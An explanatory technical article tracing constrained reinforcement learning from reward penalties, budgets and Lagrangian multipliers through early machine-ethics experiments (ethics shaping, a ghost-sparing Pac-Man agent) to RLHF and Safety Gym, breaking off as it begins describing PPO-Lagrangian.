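# From constrained ethical reinforcement learning to safety-constrained preference training of language models

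## Rewards, constraints and learning from human preferences

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring a high reward. The reward is a number that the designers attach to outcomes they want, such as points in a game. People usually also want the program to follow norms, which are conditions separate from the task itself. For example, a delivery robot should be fast without running into anyone, and a chatbot should answer questions without helping with a crime. Researchers in machine ethics and safe reinforcement learning first tried to train small agents to follow norms in grid worlds and video games. Developers of large language models, the programs behind chatbots, later met the same problem and adopted much of the mathematics.

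### Rewards and budgets

The usual starting point is the Markov decision process. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) defines one by its states, its actions, its rewards and the probabilities of moving from one state to another. In Pac-Man, the state is the position of Pac-Man, the ghosts and the remaining pellets, the action is a move in one of four directions, and the reward might be ten points for a pellet. After each move the game enters a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the old state and the action. The agent's policy is the rule, usually a probability distribution, by which it chooses an action in each state. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return, where the return is the sum of the rewards along a run. A reward t steps ahead is weighted by γᵗ in this sum, where γ is a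 discount factor between 0 and 1, so distant rewards count for less.

This set-up does not distinguish norms from the task. A designer could deduct points for each violation, which would always suffice under Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis that every goal amounts to maximizing the expected sum of a single number. Roijers and colleagues cite this hypothesis and reply mostly on practical grounds. Someone has to decide before training how much each objective counts relative to the others, and people find it harder to weigh hypothetical trade-offs than to choose among actual alternatives. Roijers and colleagues also hold that constraints differ in kind from objectives, because a policy that breaks a constraint ranks below every policy that meets all of them, whatever reward it collects. Deducting points does not guarantee this ranking. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, Bista (2026)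 gives the example of an agent that loses 100 points for a collision and still collides, because the expected reward elsewhere outweighs the penalty.

The constrained Markov decision process keeps the two apart. It adds a second number, the cost, which measures how far an action violates the norm, and a budget, the highest expected cost that the constraint allows. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) states the problem for any number of costs, each with its own limit. With a single cost it reads:

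maximize reward(π) subject to cost(π) ≤ budget

Here π is the policy, and reward(π) and cost(π) are expected discounted sums, meaning averages over everything that can happen when the agent follows π. Because the budget limits only the average cost, a budget above zero lets the agent incur cost in some cases, as *Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) makes explicit. Some researchers want a different limit for this reason, and *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the peak cost instead of the expected cost.

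If the problem is small and the probabilities are known, linear programming can solve it, according to *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025). Otherwise a common approach is to fold the constraint into one expression, the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = reward(π) − λ × (cost(π) − budget)

The multiplier λ is a weight on cost, zero or greater. Training alternates between two moves. With λ held still, the agent improves its policy on L, which comes to ordinary reinforcement learning on a new reward: the old reward minus λ times the cost. The trainer then measures how much cost the policy incurs and adjusts the multiplier:

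λ ← max(0, λ + η × (cost(π) − budget))

where η is a small step size. While the policy is over budget, λ rises and violations become more expensive. Once the policy is under budget, λ falls and the task regains weight. Bista describes the multiplier as a learned price of violating the constraint. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, point out that a fixed penalty is the special case in which η is zero and the price never moves.

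The method relies on a theorem that the constrained problem has no duality gap if some policy stays strictly under the budget (Slater's condition). This means that if we find the best attainable L for each λ, the lowest of these values equals the highest reward available within the budget. The theorem applies only to the optimum. During training, the policy can exceed the budget while the multiplier is still too low, and the multiplier can oscillate around the right value.

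### From comparisons to a trained language model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) provides a score for tasks that don't come with one, such as answering a question helpfully, whereas Pac-Man has a built-in score. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Training on web text teaches it to predict the next token, which is different from doing what a user asks. In RLHF, people compare responses, a second network learns to predict their judgments, and the language model is then trained to write responses that this network scores highly. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used this method to turn the language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT.

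About 40 contractors wrote demonstrations of good answers to about 13,000 prompts, some of them real customers' requests, and GPT-3 was fine-tuned on these demonstrations. The fine-tuned model served as the reference model for the later steps. The contractors then ranked between four and nine of the model's responses to each of some 33,000 prompts. A ranking of four contains 6 pairwise comparisons, and a ranking of nine contains 36.

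The reward model is a network that takes a prompt x and a response y and returns a number r(x, y). What ties these numbers to human choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952:

P(people prefer y₁ to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% probability of being preferred, and a response with a 2-point lead has an 88% probability. The loss for each comparison is −log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected)), and training lowers its average. The loss is 0.13 when the preferred response scores 2 points higher than the rejected one and 2.13 when it scores 2 points lower. In the second case, the next update moves the scores towards the order the human chose.

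The preference loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score leaves it unchanged. Ouyang and colleagues therefore had to set the zero themselves, by shifting the scores until the contractors' demonstrations averaged 0. The choice of zero doesn't affect how responses are ranked, but a limit such as "cost at most 4" is meaningless without a fixed zero. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) sets the zero of its separate cost model with labels of "harmful" and "harmless".

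The scores are also rough. InstructGPT's labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and reward models trained on the choices of four groups of labelers predicted those of a fifth group with 69.6% accuracy.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) then trains the language model. The model writes a response to a prompt, and the reward model scores it. Another network, the value function, predicts that score. PPO raises the probability of the response's tokens if the score is higher than predicted and lowers it if the score is lower. Clipping keeps one batch of responses from changing the language model too much. Once a token's probability has moved by a set fraction from its old value (20% in Bista's sample code), moving it further in the same direction no longer improves the objective.

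A policy that climbs a rough score will sooner or later reach responses that the reward model overrates. The KL penalty, short for Kullback–Leibler, is there to limit this. It charges the policy for drifting away from the reference model, and so keeps it, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains, out of regions where the reward model is unreliable. Ouyang and colleagues maximize the average of

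r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))

where π(y | x) is the probability that the trained model gives response y to prompt x, π_ref(y | x) is the same probability under the reference model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. They also tried mixing in some of the original web-text training, to stop the model from getting worse at standard language tasks.

The KL-penalized objective has an exact solution, which multiplies the reference probability of each response by e^(r(x, y)/β) and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Suppose the reference model gives two responses equally often and one scores 2 points higher. The trained model should then give the better response about 7 times as often with β at 1, and about 55 times as often with β at 0.5. The ratio is always finite, so a low score makes a response that violates a norm rarer, but the ideal trained model can still produce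 it if the reference model can.

The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model to the GPT-3 model of the same size 85% of the time. Progress on harm was more modest. InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful language, and it showed no significant improvement on two tests of bias.

Unlike Pac-Man, the environment Ouyang and colleagues describe is a bandit, a decision problem with a single step. A prompt arrives, the model replies, the reward model scores the reply, and the episode ends. The whole reply counts as one action. One can also treat the unfinished text as the state and the next token as the action, and *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) switches between the two views. In either view, the reward model scores the reply as a whole. According to *DPO Meets PPO* (2024), open-source PPO code assigns that entire score to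 the last token.

A game agent makes many moves, and each can earn reward, incur cost and change what is possible later. A budget in a game therefore limits the average total cost of a run. In single-reply chat training, it limits the cost of a reply, averaged over prompts and replies. Each reply is a separate training episode, so what the model writes in one cannot make the norm harder to keep in the next.

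### Three places for a norm

A designer can put a norm in the reward, in a limit on a separate cost, or in a filter that acts after the policy has chosen an action.

Putting a norm in the reward takes the least work. The norm can be explicit, as a fixed penalty, or implicit in the comparisons. When labelers rank harmful answers low, the reward model learns the norm along with their other preferences. These rankings depend on the instructions labelers receive. Ouyang and colleagues prioritized helpfulness when training InstructGPT, even where a user's request was potentially harmful, and only in the final evaluations told labelers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. Because a single score combines helpfulness and harm, it does not show how much harm the designers were prepared to accept.

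A budget makes that amount explicit, but it requires a measurable cost. Counting the ghosts Pac-Man eats is trivial, whereas scoring the harm in a paragraph of medical advice requires another learned model, which can also make errors.

An output filter blocks or replaces what the policy chooses, but doesn't train the policy. Bista's example is an assistant for people who operate a computer network. The operators' preferences shape its recommendations, while a rule checker rejects any recommendation that breaks a hard limit. The check applies to every output rather than to an average across outputs. But the filter needs a replacement for whatever it blocks, and the policy will keep proposing the same thing.

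### Three policies and a budget of 4

A small example shows how much the choice matters. Suppose an agent can follow one of three policies, and each policy's reward and cost are the same on every run. Policy A ignores the norm, B follows it partly, and C follows it fully. The last three columns show each policy's score under a fixed penalty, which is its reward minus the weight times its cost.

| Policy | Reward | Cost | Weight 0.5 | Weight 0.75 | Weight 1 |
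|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| B | 5 | 3 | 3.5 | 2.75 | 2 |
| C | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

With a fixed penalty, the agent chooses A when the weight is below 0.75 and C when it is above. It never chooses B, because B beats A only when the weight is above 1 and beats C only when the weight is below one third. A designer who wants something like B and gradually raises the weight will see the agent go straight from ignoring the norm to complying with it fully.

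Ramirez and colleagues prove the same for a smooth problem: minimize cos(x) for x between 0 and π/2, while keeping sin(x) below some level between 0 and 1. No penalty weight gives the right answer, because any weight under 1 gives the same solution as having no limit, and any weight over 1 drives sin(x) to zero. Even where a suitable weight exists, finding it can take several training runs. In an example they replicate, a search for the weight that would remove half of a neural network's parameters took seven.

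Suppose the penalty is replaced with a cost budget of 4. If the agent must choose one of the three policies, A exceeds the budget and B is the best option, with a reward of 5. An agent that can choose randomly between policies does better. Following A half the time and C half the time gives an expected cost of 4, which is within the budget, and an expected reward of 7. A mixture beats B even at B's own cost, since following A three-eighths of the time and C otherwise gives an expected cost of 3 and an expected reward of 6.25.

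The Lagrangian gives the same result. With a budget of 4, L is 10 − 4λ for policy A and 4 + 4λ for policy C. Both equal 7 at λ = 0.75, which matches the reward of the half-and-half mixture. The agent can also randomize in a single state instead of choosing randomly between whole policies. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows that, in problems that count average cost per step, this is enough to reach any point between two neighbouring optimal policies.

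This weakens the complaint against fixed penalties. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) gives the general result that when policies can be random, the attainable combinations of objective values form a convex set, and weighted sums can find every efficient policy. B was not efficient, so missing it is no loss. But the fixed penalty does not single out the half-and-half mixture either. At a weight of 0.75, A, C and all their mixtures tie at 4, and the formula does not include the budget that would break the tie.

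Ramirez and colleagues also object that lowering a penalty weight relaxes a norm just as raising a budget does, but can look like routine tuning. Randomness does not resolve this objection. The researchers limit their argument to non-negotiable requirements and concede that a constraint met on training data may be violated on new data.

The agent meets its average limit by breaking the norm half the time, at twice the budgeted cost on each occasion. Whether this mixture is acceptable depends on the norm. It is acceptable if the cost is battery wear, but not if the norm is "do not help with a crime". Dai and colleagues first write their constraint for every reply, then replace it with an average because reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee the stricter version. In the example, a limit of 4 on every run would rule out the mixture and leave B as the best choice, with 2 points less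 reward. A filter could enforce that limit without retraining. If the agent always proposed A and the filter substituted C, every run would stay within the limit and earn a reward of 4.

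## Two early experiments: ethics shaping in grid worlds and a Pac-Man agent that spares ghosts

The costs of policies A, B and C were known. Designers of real systems have to obtain such numbers themselves, and nobody can list every norm that might matter in a supermarket or on a road. Two early experiments in machine ethics tried to learn the norm from examples of behaviour instead. In *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Wu and Lin (2018) turned records of ordinary behaviour into an extra reward for an agent with some other task. In *Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration*, Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues (2018) trained a separate norm-following policy from demonstrations and used another program to select when to apply it.

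### Ethics shaping

Wu and Lin consider an agent whose designer has thought only about the task. If the agent is rewarded for obtaining a drug, it might rob the pharmacy, since its reward includes no penalty for robbery. They propose collecting data on people pursuing all sorts of goals, or none, and assuming that most people behave ethically whatever they are doing. Under that assumption, an action that people almost never take in some situation is probably wrong there, and one that nearly everyone takes is probably a duty.

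They first turn the data into a human policy, Pr_H(a | s), the estimated probability that a person in state s takes action a:

Pr_H(a | s) ∝ C^Δ(s, a) × (1 − C)^(sum of Δ(s, j) over all other actions j)

Here Δ(s, a) counts how often people chose action a in state s, shifted so that the values in each state average zero. C is a confidence level, which Wu and Lin set to 0.95. Because the shifted counts sum to zero, the formula simplifies to (C / (1 − C))^Δ(s, a), or 19^Δ(s, a). Each extra observation of an action makes it 19 times as probable relative to the others. If people went left three times and right once, the human policy favours left by 361 to 1. With real data, some of these small differences in counts would be due to chance.

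The agent has its own policy, Pr_Q(a | s), which gives higher probability to actions that it expects to bring more reward. Wu and Lin compare the two policies and add a shaping reward H(s, a) to the task reward:

- H = −c_n × D if Pr_Q(a | s) > Pr_H(a | s) and Pr_H(a | s) < τ_n
- H = +c_p × D if Pr_Q(a | s) < Pr_H(a | s) and Pr_H(a | s) > τ_p
- H = 0 otherwise

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies in state s, the average of log(Pr_Q / Pr_H) over the agent's choices. It is zero when the policies agree. The constants c_n and c_p set the strength of the penalty and the bonus. The threshold τ_n is close to zero, so the penalty applies only to actions that people hardly ever take and that the agent takes more often. The threshold τ_p is high, so the bonus applies only to actions that people strongly favour and that the agent takes less often. The shaping reward is zero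 for actions between the two thresholds, where people choose differently because their goals differ.

Suppose τ_n is 5%, and people step onto a certain square 1% of the time and go in each of the other three directions 33% of the time. If an agent steps onto the square 85% of the time and goes in each other direction 5% of the time, D is about 3.5. Once the agent steps onto the square only 10% of the time and goes in each other direction 30% of the time, D is about 0.14. The penalty therefore shrinks as the agent learns to comply, unlike a fixed penalty.

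In Wu and Lin's main test, a robot starts in one corner of a room of 10 by 10 squares and has to fetch milk from the opposite corner. It earns 20 for the milk and −1 for every other step. There are 16 babies in the room, five of them crying. Moving onto a baby's square comforts a crying baby and hurts a quiet one, but neither affects the task reward. The shortest routes take 18 steps, and there are 48,620 of them. The "people" in the data are simulated and wander at random, except that they avoid quiet babies and comfort crying ones next to them, each with probability 0.95.

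Over 1,000 runs, the agent with ethics shaping crossed fewer quiet babies and comforted more crying ones on average than an agent trained on the task reward alone. It also comforted more babies than the simulated people, who helped only those they happened to come across. Reinforcement learning passes the value of a bonus back to the squares that lead to it, so the agent can plan a route to crying babies.

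Two driving tasks gave similar results. In the first, the agent loses 20 points for a collision and gains 0.5 for driving straight, and it must avoid injured cats lying in some of the lanes. In the second, elderly people with dementia are trapped in traffic, and the agent rescues them by driving through their position. The agent can learn only from the human data whether to avoid these positions or drive through them. With ethics shaping, it hit far fewer cats in the first task, with no significant change in reward or collisions, and rescued more people in the second, with a slightly lower reward.

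### Why the best policy has to change

Ethics shaping takes its name from reward shaping, an older technique for speeding up learning. An agent that earns nothing until it reaches a distant goal learns slowly, so the designer adds small rewards along the way. But the agent may then pursue the small rewards instead of the goal. For example, if stepping onto a square earns a bonus, the agent may step on and off it forever.

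Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, trace some well-known failures of this kind to the form of the added reward, and they show which form is safe. The designer gives each state s a potential Φ(s), perhaps higher the closer it is to the goal, and adds

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

whenever the agent moves from s to s′. In the discounted sum over a whole run, each potential appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so everything cancels except the potential at the start (taking the potential at the end to be zero). The agent cannot change where it starts, so the extra reward is the same for every policy, and the best policy remains the best. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also proves a converse: adding any other kind of reward may make the agent's best policy a worse one for the original task, unless the designer knows more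 about the problem.

Ethics shaping cannot be potential-based. All 48,620 shortest routes to the milk are equally good for the task, including those that run over babies, and a potential-based reward would keep them equal. Wu and Lin need to make some of these routes worse, so their method puts the norm in the reward. Dai and colleagues later used "reward shaping" in the same sense, for a fixed penalty that they tested on a language model.

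Changing the best policy means that nothing guarantees the agent will still do its task well. In Wu and Lin's experiment, the babies did not significantly slow the agent's learning of a route to the milk, but they report results for the best-performing settings of the learning rate, the discount factor, c_n and c_p. A designer who can't try several settings and count the babies each time may get worse results.

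### Two policies for Pac-Man

Noothigattu and colleagues from IBM Research and Carnegie Mellon University chose the norm "do not eat ghosts". In their version of Pac-Man, the player earns 10 points for each dot and 500 for clearing the maze, and loses 500 if a ghost catches him and 1 for every step. Each of the two capsules in the maze scares the ghosts for 40 frames. During that time they move at half speed, and eating one earns 200 points, so the norm forbids something that the game rewards.

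Ordinary reinforcement learning on these points produced the reward policy. To learn the norm, Noothigattu and colleagues used inverse reinforcement learning, which assumes that the demonstrator was maximizing some reward and looks for one that would explain the moves. Here the reward was a weighted sum of four features: dots eaten, game won, ghosts eaten and game lost. The algorithm tries a set of weights, finds the best policy for them, compares how often each feature occurs under that policy and in the demonstrations, and adjusts the weights to bring the two closer. This produces several candidate sets of weights, and the designer picks one by looking at how the resulting policies play.

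The method doesn't find a unique answer, because different rewards can lead to the same behaviour. As a check, Noothigattu and colleagues applied it to 100 games played by the reward policy. The game's true weights are 10 for eating a dot, 500 for winning, 200 for eating a ghost and −500 for losing. The learned weights, rescaled so that a dot counts 10 again, are about 10, 569, 1,158 and −3,890. The learned weights make a ghost worth about twice as much as winning, yet according to Noothigattu and colleagues the two sets lead to almost the same optimal play.

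They then applied the method to 100 games played by a demonstrator that avoided eating ghosts. The learned weights, scaled to roughly the size of the game's own rewards, were about −930 for eating a ghost, −225 for losing, +53 for winning and +3 for a dot. Reinforcement learning on this reward produced the norm policy.

The reward policy averaged 1675.86 points over 100 games, with a best score of 2144. The highest possible score is 2170: 970 for the 97 dots, 500 for winning and 800 for eating two ghosts twice each, minus at least 100 for the steps. An agent that eats no ghosts can score at most 1370. The norm policy averaged 1268.52 points and ate three ghosts in 100 games. Its average was 93% of the no-ghost maximum, while the reward policy's was 77% of the full maximum.

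### Choosing a policy at each step

The third component, the orchestrator, chooses one of the two policies at every step. It is a contextual bandit, a program that makes choices based on information about the situation and receives a reward for each one. Here the information is a constant and the distance from Pac-Man to the nearest scared ghost. The bandit estimates how well each policy does at a given distance and how uncertain that estimate is. At each step it randomly draws a plausible value for each policy and plays the policy with the higher draw, so it still occasionally tries a policy whose estimate is uncertain.

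The bandit's reward for a choice combines both goals:

w × (r_C + γV_C(s′)) + (1 − w) × (r_R + γV_R(s′))

Here r_R is the game's reward for the step and r_C is the learned norm reward. V_R and V_C estimate the rewards that will follow from the next state s′. Without them, the bandit would account only for a move's immediate effect. Both are approximate, because V_R is calculated as if the reward policy played the rest of the game and V_C as if the norm policy did, whereas play switches between the two. The weight w is fixed between 0 and 1. Noothigattu and colleagues write it as λ, but it is not a Lagrange multiplier. At w = 0 the reward policy always plays, and at w = 1 the norm policy does.

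At moderate weights, the bandit learned to use the reward policy until Pac-Man eats a capsule, switch to the norm policy while any ghost is scared, and then switch back. This is sensible because Pac-Man can break the norm only while a ghost is scared, so the agent can pursue points freely the rest of the time. The bandit resembles a shield, which overrides an agent's action only when the action would break a rule, except that the bandit learned when to intervene.

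### The jump between 0.215 and 0.22

Noothigattu and colleagues trained the bandit for 100 games at each value of the weight w and tested it on 100 more. The agent ate many ghosts when w was 0.215 or lower, but almost none when w was above 0.22.

The agent choosing among policies A, B and C made the same jump at a weight of 0.75, and never chose the partly compliant B. In Pac-Man, A corresponds to eating every ghost within reach, B to eating one or two, and C to eating none. Each ghost adds 200 points in the game and a penalty of about 930 in the learned reward, so if the first ghost is worth eating at some weight, the next one usually is too. The gain and the penalty balance when (1 − w) × 200 = w × 930, which gives a weight w of about 0.18. This rough estimate leaves out everything that happens after the ghost is eaten, but it is close to the weight at which the jump was observed.

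A designer who would accept the agent eating one ghost per game is unlikely to get that result by tuning w, and would do better with a budget. Another option is a more complicated formula. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explores formulas that put more weight on whichever objective is doing worst. These could in principle reach the trade-offs that a weighted sum misses, but they work badly with proximal policy optimization because the usual clipping limit becomes too loose where the formula amplifies an update and too tight where it dampens one.

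The jump is surprising if one expects w to change the agent's behavior smoothly. *Building Ethically Bounded AI* (Rossi and Mattei, 2018) describes an earlier system that recommends films while respecting a parent's examples of what children may watch. Its designer can use a parameter to move smoothly between following the parent's examples and following the viewers' ratings. Rossi and Mattei, who also worked on the Pac-Man agent, present it as an extension of the same idea to decisions with many steps, but its behavior does not change smoothly with w.

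For an absolute norm such as "do not eat ghosts", the designer wants full compliance, and the jump does no harm once w is safely above it. But the location of the jump depends on the size of the rewards. *Multi-objective Model-based Policy Search for Data-efficient Learning with Sparse Rewards* (2018) criticizes weighted sums in general for this. If a ghost were worth 400 points instead of 200, the rough estimate of the jump's location would move from 0.18 to 0.30. An agent trained with w at 0.25 would then probably eat ghosts, even though the norm and its weight had not changed.

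### Why combine policies rather than rewards

Noothigattu and colleagues could have combined the task and the norm earlier in the process by adding the learned norm reward to the game's reward and training a single policy on the sum. They could also have pooled the ghost-sparing demonstrations with games played by the reward policy and learned one reward from the mixture. They kept two policies for interpretability. An observer can see which policy is acting at any moment and can tell why from the bandit's simple inputs. They criticize Wu and Lin's design because it trains only one policy, so an observer cannot see whether the task or the norm is guiding the agent.

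If Pac-Man eats a ghost, the record of which policy was in control shows whether the norm policy made a mistake or the bandit chose the wrong policy, which need different fixes. But the record does not show why a policy chose a particular move, and Noothigattu and colleagues concede that the policies themselves may not be interpretable.

The paper also gives three reasons not to let the norm policy play the whole game. Demonstrators may be good at showing what to avoid but poor at scoring points. They may not have covered every part of the environment, because some parts are dangerous and others are too dull. And the agent may find a better blend of following the norms and scoring points than any human demonstrator. These are good reasons in general, but this game is a weak test of them. The norm policy alone already scored within about 100 points of the maximum possible without eating ghosts,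 so adding the bandit could raise the score only a little.

Combining rewards also worked well the one time they tried it. To produce the demonstrations, they trained a policy on the game's own reward plus a 1,000-point penalty for eating a ghost. By their account, the policy played well and avoided ghosts as much as possible. A single reward is enough when a designer can write down the penalty, so the case for learning from demonstrations depends on situations where nobody can write it down.

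### Demonstrations with the norm written in

Neither experiment used data from people. Wu and Lin programmed the rules about babies that their walkers followed. Noothigattu and colleagues took demonstrations from the policy trained with the 1,000-point penalty, replacing 3% of its moves with random ones to imitate human error. They acknowledge that they would have preferred human demonstrations, and that nobody could train a demonstrator this way in a real application because the exact norm would be unknown.

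This limits what the results can show. Inverse reinforcement learning recovered a penalty of about 930 points from a demonstrator trained with a penalty of 1,000. That is a fair test of whether the algorithm works when a norm is present and the demonstrator follows it consistently, but it leaves open whether human behaviour contains norms in a form that an algorithm can recover. Random slips are the easiest errors to handle because they tend to average out, but people's errors often have a pattern. For example, if most drivers speed on a certain road, more data will only make speeding look more normal.

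The researchers also made the norm easy to find. Noothigattu and colleagues gave the algorithm "ghosts eaten" as one of four features, so it only had to learn that this feature's weight was large and negative. Wu and Lin's walkers had no destination, so if they avoided a direction, it was almost certainly because of the rules. Real people avoid many squares because they have no reason to go there. Wu and Lin acknowledge this problem and call for data from people with diverse goals, but their experiments don't show how diverse the goals need to be.

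The driving tasks raise a different doubt, because Wu and Lin's simulated drivers put the cats first and avoided other cars second, while many real drivers would surely rather hit an injured cat than another car. Wu and Lin say the cats stand for injured or confused people. That priority makes more sense for people, but then the ethical judgment comes from the programmers and not from the behaviour of the majority. Rodriguez-Soto points out that methods of this kind rely on the assumption that the observed behaviour is ethical. They spare the designer from defining ethical behaviour in every situation only if that assumption holds.

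Measurement was also unusually easy, since a program can count eaten ghosts or hurt babies without error. No one tried to provoke a violation. The ghosts wander around trying to catch Pac-Man, not to tempt him into eating them, and the researchers tested him in the maze where he had trained. Wu and Lin's robot observes only its own coordinates, so what it learned would be of little use if the babies were on other squares. The average of 0.03 ghosts eaten per game therefore measures behaviour in familiar conditions, without an adversary trying to cause violations.

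### Is the norm policy a moral one?

In 2019, Noothigattu and colleagues published a shorter version of their work as *Teaching AI Agents Ethical Values Using Reinforcement Learning and Policy Orchestration*. The experiment and its numbers were the same, but the new title presented the work as teaching ethical values. In *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, Knoks and Slavkovik (2026) ask whether that description is justified. Metanormative theory is a branch of philosophy that studies what domains such as morality and self-interest have in common, and what people mean when they call an action right, good or justified within one of them.

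Knoks and Slavkovik argue that if we treat the game's reward as the agent's self-interest, the policy that maximizes it is the rational one for the agent. On their view, morality is a separate domain with its own reward, and a moral policy is one that maximizes that reward. The norm policy's learned reward in Pac-Man combines points for eating dots and winning with a penalty for eating ghosts, so it belongs to neither domain. They conclude that there is no principled basis for calling the policy moral or immoral. They grant that Noothigattu and colleagues never call it moral and only "seem to imply" that it is.

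The learned reward can't serve as the cost in a constrained Markov decision process, because that cost must measure only violations and the learned reward also depends on whether Pac-Man wins. If he eats no ghosts in two games but wins only one, the games score differently even though both comply fully. In Pac-Man, this can be fixed by counting the ghosts eaten and ignoring the other features. It would be harder to fix in a setting where nobody knew in advance which feature the norm was about.

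A separate moral reward does not guarantee a good norm either. Knoks and Slavkovik discuss "Cake or Death", an example by Abel, MacGlashan and Littman (2016) in which an agent doesn't know whether it is ethical to bake people a cake or to kill three of them. The agent can act at once or first ask a companion, and the best policy is to ask and then do whichever is ethical. Moral terms apply to this example because its reward is explicitly ethical, but in one of the two cases that reward makes killing three people the right thing to do.

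They are less critical of a design by Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, which gives each value its own reward and ranks the rewards in strict order of priority. The agent does as well as it can on the highest value, then on the next, and so on. Unlike a single number, this leaves room for different kinds of moral reason. Their main objection is that the order never changes. Saving a drowning child is more important than keeping a promise to meet a friend for dinner, but in other situations keeping a promise might come first. They also object to treating the agent's own achievement as one of the ethical values, since the agent may then put its task ahead of a lower-ranked moral value.

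### Norms as formulas

In *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Makarova and Abbas (2025) separate the task from the norm by expressing the task as an ordinary reward and the norm as a formula in deontic logic, the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition. For example, a formula can require that, with a probability of at least 0.5, the agent eventually reaches its goal and avoids a pit on the way. The agent looks for the policy with the highest reward among those that satisfy the formula.

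A threshold of 0.99 would allow at most one run in a hundred to break the norm, whereas a budget on average cost limits the average total of violations. A formula can also describe the order of events. Makarova and Abbas imagine a home care robot whose reward encourages it to help with a shower, breakfast and medication as quickly as possible. The fastest order may not be the proper one, since most people expect breakfast after the shower, and medication should usually follow breakfast.

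Methods that learn norms from behaviour were already known to have trouble with the order of events. Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz argued in 2017 that inverse reinforcement learning cannot infer a norm that depends on earlier events unless the state contains a record of them. Wu and Lin replied that their method could drop older observations from its counts, so that old norms would disappear as behaviour changed. This would help with norms that change over the years, but not with norms that require one event to happen before another.

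Specifying duties in logic still relies on numerical rewards. In the system that Makarova and Abbas use, an agent's duty is whatever holds when it acts optimally, which means that a second, implicit reward underlies the formula. Their algorithm also finds only a local optimum, a policy that satisfies the formula but may not earn the highest possible reward. And someone has to write the formula, which is work that ethics shaping and inverse reinforcement learning were meant to avoid.

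## Safety Gym and the Lagrangian method for constrained agents

In 2019, Ray, Achiam and Amodei of OpenAI argued in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that budgets, such as at most one eaten ghost per game, should be the standard way to state safety requirements for learning agents. Neither early experiment had given its agent a budget. The three also released Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks for comparing methods that enforce one.

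### Robots, tasks and hazards

A Safety Gym environment puts one of three robots in a cluttered area. Point moves on a flat plane, with one control for turning and one for moving forwards or backwards. Car has two independently driven wheels and must coordinate them even to go straight. Doggo has four legs with three controls each, so it must learn to walk before it can do anything else. The robot's task is to reach a series of goal positions, press a series of buttons or push a box to a series of goals.

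While doing its task, the robot should stay out of marked circles on the ground, avoid fragile vases, pillars and moving objects called gremlins, and not press the wrong button. It senses roughly where these things are through simulated lidar. Three robots, three tasks and two densities of clutter make 18 environments. Nine more have no hazards, so that researchers can check whether a robot can do the task at all.

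At every step, the simulator returns a reward and a cost. The reward is small for progress toward a goal and larger for completing one. The cost is 1 if the robot is doing something unsafe and 0 if it isn't. Episodes last 1,000 steps, and the experiments limit the average total cost per episode to 25, so a robot could spend an average of 2.5% of its time doing something unsafe.

Safety Gym changes the layout with every episode, so its robot has to learn to avoid hazards in general, whereas Wu and Lin's robot could memorize where the babies were. Violations are still as easy to count as eaten ghosts in Pac-Man, because the simulator registers every contact.

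### Choosing an outcome instead of a weight

OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) argues for budgets with the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. The designer chooses an acceptable collision rate instead of a fixed fine, and the algorithm adjusts the fine until the car meets that rate.

Ray and colleagues give two reasons for preferring constraints to fixed penalties. A designer can't work out before training which penalty will produce the desired level of safety, and a penalty that eventually produces a safe agent does not keep the agent safe while it learns. *Constrained Policy Optimization* illustrates the first problem with a simulated four-legged robot that earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a narrower area. With a penalty weight of 1, the robot violated the constraint heavily, and with a weight of 5,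 it never learned to earn any reward.

"Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning" also points out that safety requirements usually have a saturation point, beyond which fewer violations no longer make a system meaningfully safer. The budget for violations can be set at that point. A weighted sum of reward and safety has no such threshold, so an agent trained on it keeps giving up reward for unnecessary safety.

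Critics of constraints reply that someone still has to define the cost. If the designer forgets to penalize something dangerous, a cost budget won't prevent it, so the problem of specifying what people want has moved from the reward to the cost. Ray and colleagues answer that people can teach an agent a cost function with the techniques used to teach rewards, such as comparing behaviours. They also conjecture that separating what an agent should do from what it shouldn't makes norms easier to learn and reuse. For example, a cost for hitting people applies whatever a robot is building, while a reward for assembling one product is of little use for assembling another.

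This answer is reasonable but untested in Safety Gym, where programmers wrote every cost. It shows that a learned cost would fit into the framework but doesn't show that the cost would be accurate. OpenAI listed combining constraints with human preferences as one of three open problems that most interested the team.

### One round of PPO-Lagrangian

PPO-Lagrangian adds a multiplier to proximal policy optimization, the algorithm that trained InstructGPT. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, set out a version of the training loop. A round has four steps:

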